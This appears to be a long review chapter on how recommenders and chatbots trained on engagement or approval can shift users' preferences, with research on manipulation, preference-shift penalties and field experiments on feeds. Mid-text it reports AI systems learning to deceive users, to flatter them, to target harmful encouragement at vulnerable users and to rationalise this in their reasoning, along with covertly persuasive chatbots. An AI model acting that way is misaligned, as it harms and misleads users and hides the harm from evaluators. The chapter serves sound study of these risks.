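Sparse answers are a serious obstacle to training a personalized model, but a few hundred answers are enough for a useful check. The people in the example paper's public log are anonymous and cannot be questioned. Instead, 400 volunteers could browse a feed of similar videos, then each choose, from two videos they had seen, the one they would rather have been shown.

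If 260 of the 400 people choose the video they watched longer, watch time agrees with stated preference 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. The margin of error is about five percentage points.

That figure puts the paper's main result in perspective. The new model orders 71 percent of pairs correctly by watch time. If its mistakes are unrelated to the cases where watch time and stated preference disagree, it will match stated preferences in this share of pairs:

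$$0.71 \times 0.65 + 0.29 \times 0.35 \approx 0.56$$

The best earlier method, which predicts watch time with 68 percent accuracy, would match what people say they want about 55 percent of the time. A three-percentage-point improvement in predicting watch time shrinks to about one point in predicting what people say they want. The authors could avoid the assumption about mistakes by running both models on the surveyed pairs, but they would need thousands of pairs to detect such a small difference reliably.

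Careless answers would also pull the agreement towards 50 percent. The authors could estimate this effect by asking people some of the questions twice. If volunteers repeat their answer only 85 percent of the time, no training signal could be expected to agree with them perfectly. The paper should also give the exact question, how many people declined to answer and when the others answered, since people asked the next day may report regrets that they would not have reported immediately.

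An average can hide the cases that matter most. On Twitter, people slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall but not its political ones. The example paper could report agreement separately for news, comedy and other types of video, if it has enough answers for each.

How well clicks appear to match stated preferences also depends on the measure. In Park's audit, the topics that users said they wanted matched the ones they clicked on better than chance would predict, but covered only part of what they clicked on most. Suppose someone selects three topics and clicks mostly on three, with one in common. If a match requires only one shared topic, this counts as a match, although just one of the five topics appears on both lists.

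Authors with no budget for volunteers can look for other signals in the log. For example, they could count how often the user had marked the longer-watched video in a pair "not interested". Pressing such a button is also behaviour, and most people rarely do it, but a high count would be a clear warning that watch time is the wrong target.

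## Why a system that learns preferences may also change them

Recommenders and chatbots influence the people whose preferences they estimate, and some ways of training them reward that influence. A survey can show how well watch time matches what people want today, but not whether they would want the same things if the app had shown them something else for the past month.

### Influence, preference shift and manipulation

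Influence is any effect a system has on what people do, believe, feel or want. A preference shift is a kind of influence in which what the system showed a user at least partly caused a change in what they want. Either can be welcome. For example, software that chooses maths exercises has to change what pupils believe to be useful, and someone may open a music app hoping to acquire a taste for jazz.

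Manipulation is influence of an objectionable kind, but researchers disagree about what makes it objectionable. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, sort the proposed definitions by four features:

- Incentive: changing people would raise the system's score in training.
- Intent: the system acts as if it were planning how its effect on someone serves its objective. This implies nothing about consciousness.
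- Covertness: people do not know how the system is trying to change them.
- Harm: they end up worse off than they would otherwise have been.

All four are hard to use in a definition. A system may have an incentive and never act on it. There is no agreed way to measure intent, yet a definition that leaves it out would cover a system that did something harmful once by accident. Calling a change harmful is a value judgement, and a contentious one if the change is to someone's political views.

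The main dispute is over whether manipulation must be covert. Carroll, Chan and colleagues think it probably must. In their view, someone who knows about the influence has been persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they do not. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that a system can manipulate even people who know how it works. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) takes a middle position and treats covertness as a good but sometimes misleading proxy for manipulation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective hidden from them. Most people know that a video app's owner wants them to keep watching, but few know how the ranking works, so it is unclear whether a feed that changed their tastes would meet that definition.

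In a technical paper, researchers can avoid most of this argument by writing about preference shifts. They can measure a shift, or admit that they have not measured it, without deciding what the system intended.

### When changing someone's tastes pays

A recommender can aim for the next click or for the most clicks over a longer period. The long-term objective is a sum of rewards:

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(a_t, u_t)\right], \qquad u_{t+1} = f(u_t, a_t)$$

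Here $a_t$ is what the system recommends in week $t$, $u_t$ is what the user prefers that week, and $r$ is the resulting number of clicks. In the second equation, next week's preferences depend on this week's recommendation, so the system can raise total clicks either by serving the user's tastes or by changing them.

Suppose a service shows a user either content N or content S each week. N gets 0.5 clicks a week on average, however often it appears. S gets 0.4 at first, but one week of exposure gives the user a lasting taste for it, and it gets 0.9 from then on.

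| Plan | First week | Each later week | Ten-week total | Ten-week total by the user's original tastes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N every week | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| S every week | 0.4 | 0.9 | 8.5 | 4.0 |

A system that maximises only the next click chooses N, which gets 0.5 clicks against 0.4 for S. The user never sees S, so the system makes the same choice every week. A system that maximises the ten-week total chooses S, losing 0.1 clicks in the first week and gaining 0.4 in each of the other nine. Looking two weeks ahead is enough to favour S, which by then leads by 1.3 clicks to 1.0.

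S is the worse choice by the user's original tastes. Whether that matters depends on what S is. A user may be grateful to have come to love string quartets but not betting tips, even though the click totals would be the same in both cases.

A system can learn to change its users without anyone programming it to do so. Reinforcement learning adjusts a system by trial and error towards actions that bring more total reward. If the system occasionally tries S, it can discover that the weeks after S bring more reward, even if it contains no description of the user's tastes. Carroll, Chan and colleagues note the irony that platforms originally became interested in long-term objectives partly to reduce clickbait, which attracts clicks but later disappoints users, yet pursuing those objectives creates an opportunity for slower kinds of manipulation that are harder to detect.

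Aiming only for the next click is not a complete safeguard either. Suppose the service shows S once at random, as many services do to learn about their users. The system then compares 0.9 for S with 0.5 for the alternative, and chooses S every week from then on.

### Incentives hidden from a short-sighted learner

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, studied what happens when engineers rely on a system's short-sightedness. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's input data caused by the system's own behaviour, such as a change in what its users like or in who its users are. They distinguish between whether an incentive exists and whether a learner can detect it. The reward for showing S exists whether or not the system looks ahead, but it is hidden from a system that looks only at the next click. Changing the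 training method can reveal it, even if the stated objective stays the same.

One test of this used a game in which a learner plays repeatedly against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round, but it lowers the next round's score by a full point. A learner that counts only the current round should therefore defect, just as the short-sighted recommender should choose N, and simple learners almost always did defect.

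The researchers then added population-based training, a common method that runs many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each learner's objective still covered only the current round. But learners that happened to cooperate did better in later rounds, so the method copied them, and large populations often ended up cooperating.

Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from the rewards that have followed it, failed the test without any copying. A learner that usually repeats its last action mostly cooperates after cooperating, which earns 0, or defects after defecting, which earns minus one half. Cooperation can then look at least as good as defection. In three of five runs, the learner kept cooperating about 80 to 90 percent of the time.

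Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service in which reading about a topic increases a user's interest in it, and satisfied users return more often. Population-based training improved the recommender's accuracy sooner, but users' interests also drifted faster and further. The extra drift appeared only once accuracy passed 60 percent. The simulation shows that the choice of training method can increase drift if users' interests can change. It doesn't measure how easily real readers' interests change, because the researchers built the drift into it.

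A company can create the same effect without population-based training by testing several short-sighted rankings for ten weeks each and keeping the one with the most clicks. If one of them happens to favour S, it will win. Carroll, Chan and colleagues make a similar point about repeatedly retraining and tuning ordinary recommenders. The example paper's model predicts only which of two videos someone will watch longer, so the paper could truthfully state that the model does not plan ahead. That claim might not hold for a service that tuned the model to keep users coming back.

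### A simulated recommender that polarises its users

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) examines systems that plan ahead. "User tampering" is when a recommender changes people's opinions or preferences in order to increase their later engagement. By their definition, tampering is learnable if the system can affect users' preferences and would gain reward by doing so. A system exploits it if, in at least one situation, it makes a different recommendation from the one it would have learned to make if recommendations did not change preferences.

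The ten-week system in the worked case meets both definitions because it chooses S but would choose N if exposure had no effect. It would meet them even if S were string quartets and the user were delighted, so the definitions describe a mechanism, whether or not it harms anyone.

Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender that made 30 recommendations to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user began with a 40 percent chance of clicking on left-wing articles and a 10 percent chance for each of the other two kinds. Whenever the recommender showed users an article from the opposing side, they became more likely to click on their own side's articles, up to a limit of 75 percent. Kasirzadeh and Evans took this rule from research on social media but simplified it heavily.

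The Q-learning recommender developed a three-phase strategy. With left-wing users, it tested their reactions to left-wing and centrist articles for roughly the first quarter of the session. In the second quarter, it showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on. Having made them more partisan, it showed them left-wing articles for the second half. It did the reverse with right-wing users. Centrists did not react to opposing articles, and it showed them what they already liked.

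A much simpler recommender earned similar rewards. It chose sources at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with whichever had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training repeatedly produced the polarising strategy even though a safer one did about as well. The result also suggests that a company might lose little by ruling such strategies out, at least in a simulation this simple. The simulated users had no interests beyond politics and could change in only one way, which the recommender was able to discover.

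### Ignoring the clicks that come from a changed taste

One remedy is to stop rewarding the system for changing users' preferences. It is very hard to specify which preferences a user ought to have, and Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose a method that avoids having to do so in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. The method separates a recommendation's effects by the path they take, so that the system is rewarded for clicks that come directly from the recommendation but not for clicks that come from its effect on the user's preferences.

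To do this, the designers estimate how preferences would develop under some default behaviour, and calculate future rewards as if they had developed that way. In the worked example, the later clicks that S gains by creating a taste for itself would not count. The system would choose N because S would be worth 0.4 and N 0.5.

They illustrate the idea with a robot trying to reach an ice cream before it melts, while a person blocks the short path. An ordinary reward-maximising robot pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. A robot trained with a path-specific objective takes the long path, because it gains nothing from moving the person. But if the person is already in the river, it takes the short path. A recommender trained this way would likewise start showing S to a user who had picked up a taste for it from a friend.

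Farquhar and colleagues used Krueger's simulated news service to test a method that removes the system's incentive to change users' interests. The method slowed but did not stop the drift in those interests, with little loss of accuracy. The simulated users become more interested in whatever they see, so even random recommendations changed them. Removing the incentive protects people only if unintended changes are usually harmless, which Farquhar and colleagues say is hard to prove. They also tested Krueger and colleagues' idea of rotating learners between separate groups of users so that none stays long enough to benefit from a change it has caused. This reduced drift at first but increased it in the long run, partly because it made the recommendations more accurate.

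### Predicting preference shifts and penalising them

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose that companies predict how a new recommender would change its users before releasing it. Their method has four steps:

1. Learn a user model from logs. The logs record the lists that earlier recommenders displayed and the items people picked. A neural network estimates a person's next preferences from their history. Since nobody can observe preferences directly, the researchers assume a formula that converts preferences into choices, an extension of the Bradley-Terry idea to longer lists. They adjust the network until its predicted choices match the recorded ones.
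2. Predict the shifts. The new recommender produces a list for a simulated user, and the user model picks an item. The list and the choice join the user's history, and the model estimates the preferences again. Repeating this for many users shows where the recommender would take them.
3. Compare the result with a baseline. One baseline is the preferences people started with. Another is the preferences they would develop if the service showed them random items, which stands in for having no recommender at all.
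4. Penalise departures from the baselines when training the new recommender.

The training objective in the last step adds two terms to ordinary engagement:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \Big( r(x_t, u_t) + \nu_1\, r(x_t, u_0) + \nu_2\, r(x_t, u_t^{\text{random}}) \Big)\right]$$

The score for the item the user picks, $x_t$, depends on how well it matches the user's current preferences, their initial preferences $u_0$, and the preferences they would have had under random recommendations. An item that appeals only to a taste the recommender has created scores lower than one the person would have enjoyed anyway, and the weights $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ set the strength of this penalty.

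Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users, whose true preferences they could look up. They gave all three terms equal weight. The table shows the average total value of the items users picked over a session.

| Recommender | By current tastes (engagement) | By initial tastes | By tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
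| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender without a penalty produced the most engagement, but the items it recommended had no value when judged by users' original tastes. Adding the penalty fixed this but cut engagement by about 30 percent, from 7.49 to 5.28. The paper calls this loss slight, but a company that treats a 0.1 percent gain in its tests as significant would disagree.

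A real company could not look up its users' true preferences, so the researchers also trained recommenders entirely on the learned user model. Measured against the true preferences, the penalised recommender still did far better, with a total of 15.52 across the three measures, compared with 3.36 for the unpenalised one. The learned model had predicted a total of 7.17 for the unpenalised recommender. Its predictions ranked the two correctly but badly underestimated how far the unpenalised one would take people from their original tastes.

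These results come from an environment that the researchers designed to reward shifts in preferences, by making users with certain tastes more predictable. Real preferences also depend on beliefs, friends and events outside the app, so a company would need much more varied data to model them. The formula linking preferences to choices would be partly a guess. Still, the first two steps use only records that a video app already keeps. Even a rough forecast of this kind would be more useful to a paper's readers than a sentence saying that shifts are possible.

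### Which changes would users welcome?

The worked case shows how much the choice of baseline matters. Suppose a random recommender shows N or S with equal chance each week. Most users would meet S within two weeks and acquire the taste, so ten weeks of S score about 8.0 against the random baseline. With equal weights, S scores 8.5 + 4.0 + 8.0 = 20.5 and N scores 5.0 on each term, or 15.0 in total, so the penalised system would still choose S. Even without the random baseline, N would win only if the term for initial tastes had more than 3.5 times the weight of engagement.

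The penalty is too weak if S is betting tips, but a stronger one would deprive the user of something they might love if S is string quartets. Ashton and Franklin object to all such baselines for this reason, and argue that the missing information is the user's meta-preferences, their preferences about their own preferences. Causal analysis can show that a recommender changed someone, but only that person can say whether the change was welcome. For example, someone can enjoy a film and wish they did not. One of the two authors dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, and would presumably thank a recipe app that brought this about.

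One proposal is to ask people before showing them content that is likely to change them, much as film ratings warn viewers. A service could also tell users what it believes they like and let them correct it. Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest that Meta could ask people how much time they want to spend on Facebook next month and take the answer into account when ranking content. It could ask again after a change to find out whether users approve.

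What users say they want after using a system is weaker evidence than what they said before, because a system that has changed their tastes may also have changed how they judge the result. But people cannot always foresee what they will come to value, so their earlier answers are imperfect too. Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommender could also influence meta-preferences (people's preferences about their own preferences), and Carroll, Chan and colleagues point out that some users' wishes conflict with the platform's interests. Still, if someone said in January that they wanted less betting content and was watching twice as much by March, that is better evidence of an unwelcome shift than any random baseline could provide.

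Users may also resist a recommender's influence. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models people who click less whenever their opinions have moved too far from where they began. If the recommendations and their friends' opinions both stay far from their original view, their chance of clicking falls towards zero, and the recommender can influence them only through friends who keep clicking. The model assumes that people notice how far they have moved and that their opinions drift back when left alone. Both assumptions are doubtful for gradual changes in taste, which are the kind that a long-term objective rewards.

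### Chatbots trained on users' approval

A chatbot that learns from its users' ratings has a similar incentive. It can earn a thumbs-up by helping a user, or by influencing the user's state of mind so that they give one. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to see which it would learn. Other language models simulated the users and rated the replies. The researchers trained the chatbot on these ratings, collected new conversations with the updated version, and repeated the process.

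One experiment trained a chatbot on user feedback in four situations. In one, users described a harmful urge, such as taking drugs, and rewarded encouragement. In another, users asked political questions and rewarded agreement. The chatbot learned to provide both. In a third, users asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of the trip.

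Only the fourth situation closely matches the worked case. In it, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, for the first time. Those who went ahead had a good experience in the short term and gave higher ratings later in the conversation. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. It got higher ratings by changing what people did, as the recommender gained by showing S. The other three situations involve flattery and deception, which a system can learn without changing anyone's preferences.

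In these tests, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic. The researchers therefore repeated the first situation with a mixed population in which only 2 percent of users did so. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from background details and encouraged their harmful urges, while giving everyone else sensible advice. This result matters most for impact statements because the harm is hard to detect. Even if every reply to the vulnerable users were harmful, a random sample of 100 conversations would contain only about two such replies. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this chatbot and the original.

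The usual remedies helped only partly. Mixing in safety training data, even as much as 75 percent of the total, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, though it improved scores on the standard tests. Using a second language model to remove harmful conversations before training stopped the chatbot making false statements about bookings. However, the chatbot then learned to steer users away from booking, which the second model was less likely to catch.

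When Williams and colleagues let the chatbot reason in writing before answering, it nearly always justified harmful advice as for the user's own good. Intent is therefore even harder to use as a test for manipulation, because a written motive may not reflect what produced the behaviour.

Williams and colleagues did not include real users in their experiment, for reasons of cost and ethics. They argue that their conclusions require only that a few real people reward harmful replies, which is easy to believe. Their models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, are also small by 2026 standards. The experiment shows that training on approval can produce targeted harm, but not how often this happens in commercial chatbots.

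### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A milder version of the problem reached the public on 24 and 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o. It was then a main model in ChatGPT, which some 500 million people were using each week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the new version flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the old version the next day.

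The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, OpenAI believed that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward that had been limiting sycophancy. It did not publish an experiment that separated the causes.

Before release, some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but the offline evaluations looked good and the users in a small A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI trusted the A/B test, but its A/B tests track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so a model that had learned to win approval was likely to do well on them whether or not it was helping people. None of the checks required for release measured sycophancy.

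OpenAI's account shows that a large company can train and test a model on users' approval and still miss a fault that becomes obvious within days. It does not show that the update changed anyone's lasting preferences, though a few days would have been a short time to find out.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. That should discourage flattery that people soon tire of. But recommender platforms made the same change to reduce clickbait, and it has the same drawback here. A chatbot rewarded for satisfaction over months can score higher by changing what satisfies its users, or by making them depend on it. Whether this happens depends on the training method and on what else the company rewards, so a paper proposing such an objective should report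 how users' wishes change as well as how satisfied they are.

The 2026 paper *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* builds on experiments by Shen and colleagues, in which chatbots with a hidden aim measurably changed people's beliefs, at least in the short term, while giving them everyday advice. It uses the same kind of deliberately manipulative chatbot to test whether disclosing the chatbot's tactics on screen can limit the change. Because designers gave these chatbots their hidden aims, such experiments can show how much a manipulative chatbot changes people's beliefs, but not how often ordinary training on user feedback would produce one.

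## Measured effects of feeds and chatbots on people

Randomised experiments have shown that feeds and chatbots can change what people think and feel. Most of the effects were small, and several large experiments found none. An author who cites one of these experiments needs to know exactly what the researchers varied, since a narrow result is easy to misread as proof that a risk is serious or imaginary.

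### The 2020 Facebook and Instagram experiment

During the 2020 US election campaign, academics working with Meta gave some consenting Facebook and Instagram users a feed that showed the newest posts first instead of the usual algorithmic feed. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) report in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* that these users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil language. The researchers detected no significant change in the users' political attitudes, political knowledge or hostility towards the other party (affective polarisation).

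In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) cut posts from like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 Facebook users and found no measurable effect on eight measures of attitude. In a related experiment, Guess and colleagues removed all reshared posts from some Facebook users' feeds for three months. This did not change their political attitudes either, according to Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs (2023). But participants ended up knowing less about the news, the science news site Scimex reports, so a feed can affect people without changing their politics.

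These experiments rule out large, quick effects on attitudes better than they rule out slow ones. *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?*, by a fellow of the Integrity Institute, puts the effect on affective polarisation at less than 0.03 standard deviations after a month and a half, compared with a nationwide rise of 1.1 standard deviations. An effect of 0.03 that kept growing at the same rate would reach 1.1 in under five years. Nobody knows whether such effects accumulate. The fellow sees other reasons to doubt that social media contributed much to the rise, but concludes that the experiments were too small to settle the question.

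The Facebook and Instagram experiment changed the feeds of only some users. If a ranking algorithm rewards angry posts, people may write more of them, and users with a chronological feed will see those posts too. Milli and colleagues, who ran the Twitter audit, point out that the experiment could not measure this effect.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The Facebook and Instagram experiment tested the effects of losing an algorithmic feed. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of both losing and gaining one. In 2023, X let users choose between a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed and an algorithmic feed that reordered those posts and added others. Working independently of X, the researchers recruited active users in the United States, randomly assigned each to one of the feeds and paid them to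 stay on it for about seven weeks. The final survey had 4,965 respondents.

Before the experiment, 76 percent of participants had used the algorithmic feed and 24 percent the chronological one. Random assignment therefore produced four groups. The table shows the percentage of each group to which each statement applied, except in the third row, which shows an average score out of 100.

| Measure | Stayed on chronological | Chronological to algorithmic | Stayed on algorithmic | Algorithmic to chronological |
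|---|---|---|---|---|
| Considered the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6 | 25.2 | 23.4 | 22.4 |
| Did not view Ukraine's president positively | 33.4 | 40.9 | 41.0 | 40.2 |
| Shared Republican policy priorities | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0 | 11.7 | 9.8 | 10.0 |

Among people who started on the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on moved all four measures in a conservative direction. Gauthier and colleagues combined the questions about policy and current events into a single index, which rose by 0.12 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). That would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. People switched to the algorithm also used X more.

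Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. The index changed by 0.02, and the estimate was precise enough that a reversal of 0.12 would have been obvious. Neither switching the algorithm on nor switching it off significantly changed affective polarisation or party identification.

### Why an off-switch test can miss a lasting effect

Gauthier and colleagues propose that the algorithm leads people to accounts they then keep following. They used a browser extension to record the first 100 posts in participants' feeds. Political activists wrote 27.3 percent of the posts in the algorithmic feed and 21.5 percent in the chronological one. News organisations wrote 11.3 percent of the posts in the algorithmic feed and 26.7 percent in the chronological one. People who switched to the algorithm began following more conservative activists. People who left it kept following the same accounts,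 and posts from those accounts kept appearing in their chronological feed.

A simple model shows why this matters. Suppose the algorithm shifts someone's attitudes by *d* through the posts it is currently adding, and by *f* through accounts they have started to follow. A new user of the algorithm gets both effects. A long-standing user who switches it off loses *d* but keeps *f*:

$$\text{effect of switching on} = d + f \qquad\qquad \text{effect of switching off} = f - (d + f) = -d$$

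If *d* is 0.02 and *f* is 0.10, switching the algorithm on changes attitudes by 0.12, but switching it off changes them by only −0.02, which most experiments could not distinguish from zero. The Facebook and Instagram experiment tested switching the algorithm off, so its result suggests that *d* was small on those platforms but provides almost no evidence about *f*.

The table fits this explanation. The three groups that had used the algorithm gave similar answers, and the group that stayed on the chronological feed answered differently. That comparison is only suggestive, because people had chosen their own starting feed. The same pattern would appear if people kept an opinion once they had formed it, whoever they followed.

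The direct evidence about accounts is less certain than the survey results because it comes only from the minority of participants who ran the browser extension. After the seven weeks, the chronological feeds of people newly exposed to the algorithm contained 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of those who had never switched. A press summary, Nature Asia's *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026), describes the political effects as persisting after users return to a chronological feed. The researchers inferred this. A direct test would have required switching people to the algorithm, switching them back and surveying them later.

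### How well the X result holds up

The result depends on the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed. With so few, the true effect could be a third of the estimate or nearly double it. Choosing that feed took some effort, and the people who did so were on average slightly older and more educated than the others, and more likely to use X for serious news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the two starting groups to resemble each other and got much the same results, but they could not adjust for traits they had not measured, such as a desire for control. If such traits make people react more strongly to an algorithm, the difference between the effects of switching it on and switching it off would partly reflect who was in each group.

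Dropout is a smaller concern. About 22 percent of participants left before the final survey, at almost the same rate for both assigned feeds. The rate was slightly higher among people who had to change feeds (22.7 percent) than among those who did not (20.9 percent). The researchers calculated how much the results could change if the extra dropouts had all held extreme views, and concluded that dropout did not explain the results.

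Some participants ignored their assigned feed. In the survey, 85 percent said they had kept to it always or most of the time, and among those who ran the browser extension, 89 percent were on the correct feed. This does not undermine the finding, because noncompliance makes the groups more alike and so tends to hide an effect.

Seven weeks of the algorithm changed views on topical questions, where opinions may be less settled, but did not change partisanship or polarisation. This limits what authors can claim. Most of the change in views seems to have occurred among Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to test this reliably. The example paper could cite the study as evidence that a feed can have effects that outlast its use, but it could not reuse the figure of 0.12, which is specific to one platform's political content in the summer of 2023.

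### Moving hostile posts up or down

Affective polarisation did change in an experiment that targeted hostile posts. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues recruited Democrats and Republicans who used X during the 2024 election campaign (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025). A browser extension intercepted each person's feed, and a language model scored the political posts for eight features, such as animosity towards the other party and support for undemocratic practices. Posts with at least four of these counted as hostile.

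After three days without changes, the extension changed some participants' feeds for a week. In one experiment it moved hostile posts far down the feed, and in the other it added more of them. Each experiment had a control group with an unaltered feed, and 1,256 people completed the study.

Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more were 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare each shift to about three years of change in American public opinion. Both estimates are quite uncertain, with confidence intervals that narrowly exclude zero.

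People also reported more anger and sadness while using the feed with extra hostile posts, and less of both when the extension moved such posts down. These differences were gone by the survey after the experiment. The warmer or colder feelings towards the other party remained the next day, but the researchers did not follow people for longer.

Moving hostile posts down cut people's exposure to them by 91 percent, whereas switching between X's own feeds, the treatment in Gauthier's study, changes many kinds of content at once. That may be why only the targeted experiment affected polarisation. That experiment also took place in an election season, on desktop computers, among people whose feeds were at least 5 percent political.

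Neither version significantly changed how long people spent on X or how often they liked and reshared posts. As in the Bluesky experiment, the effect on people did not show up in usage figures.

### Slanted recommendations on a copy of YouTube

Video is closer to the example paper's subject, and the evidence that video recommendations have political effects is weak. For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a site that resembled YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 people in total. In the first three, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose each next video from four recommendations, watching up to five in total. For some participants, two recommendations agreed with the last video and two opposed it, while for others, three agreed and one opposed.

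The slanted recommendations raised the share of liberal videos in liberals' choices by 6 percentage points and lowered it in conservatives' choices by 12 points. In one experiment, moderates who began with a liberal video watched for 7.3 minutes longer under the slanted system, a large difference given that the average session lasted 23 minutes.

Participants' opinions hardly changed. The few significant shifts were 0.05 or less on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), and all came from one experiment. The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole" idea by showing some people increasingly extreme videos. Their opinions changed no more than those of people whose videos stayed at the same level of extremity.

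A 23-minute session cannot show what years of viewing would do, and the recommendations were not personalised to anyone's history. The experiments would also have missed an effect confined to a few people. If one viewer in a hundred moved by half the length of the scale, the average would shift by 0.005, far below the 0.02 to 0.04 that the first three experiments could reliably detect. Liu and colleagues say that they cannot rule out such a group, and that they had already recruited nearly as many people as they could for such long sessions.

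### Flattering answers from chatbots

The chatbot that learned to encourage harmful urges did so with simulated users, but *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested how flattery affects real people. The researchers first gave 11 language models questions from people seeking advice and found that the models endorsed the person's actions 49 percent more often than human advisers did. On 2,000 posts from an online forum where members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51 percent of the time. The models, which included GPT-4o, are no longer current, so these percentages may not apply to the chatbots of late 2026.

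Three experiments with 2,405 people then measured the effect of such answers. In the most realistic one, 800 people each discussed a conflict from their own life with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers set the chatbot to either endorse the user's behaviour or disapprove of it. On a seven-point scale, people who received endorsement rated themselves about one point more in the right than the others did, and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

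In the other two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a conflict, read one reply and then wrote to the other person. Half of those who read a flattering reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75 percent of those who read a critical one. Whether participants were told that the reply came from a human or an AI did not significantly change its effect on their judgement.

Participants rated the flattering answers 9 to 15 percent higher and were more willing to use the chatbot again. This is the most important result for a system that learns from ratings, because the answers that made people less willing to make amends would also have earned higher scores.

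The experiments had no neutral condition, so some of the gap may come from criticism making people less sure of themselves rather than flattery making them surer. Cheng and colleagues explain that a neutral comparison was difficult because people often took neutral answers as approval. The experiments also measured intentions straight after one conversation, so they don't show how many people failed to apologise in real life, or whether months of flattery would have a larger effect.

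### Covert and open persuasion

In most persuasion experiments, people talk to a chatbot about a subject the researchers have chosen. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied what happens when people choose their own subjects. They built a chatbot service, gave people four weeks to get used to it, then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for eight weeks.

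One group used a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could arise naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end one of them had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and one open conversation moved it by 0.36. These shifts correspond to changes of 1 and 21 percentage points in support for a payment of $1,500 a month. The 1-point estimate has a confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7, so it is compatible with no effect.

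The main obstacle was that the subject rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had encountered it, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the service for everyone. Even then, 40 percent of the group never saw it mentioned. Rarity does not fully explain the weak effect, because even among people the arguments reached, the estimated shift was 0.068, less than a fifth of the effect of an open conversation. The covert remarks were also much shorter, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in open conversations.

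Timing may also have widened the gap. Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterward, but by then some of the covert remarks were weeks old. In a separate test, they paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed to praise social media. Participants' opinions of social media were 0.17 standard deviations higher at first and 0.10 higher three weeks later, so part of a chatbot's influence can last for weeks.

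This result is reassuring about hidden campaigns on a single political issue, but much less so about flattery, because a chatbot has few natural chances to mention basic income but can flatter someone whenever they ask for advice.

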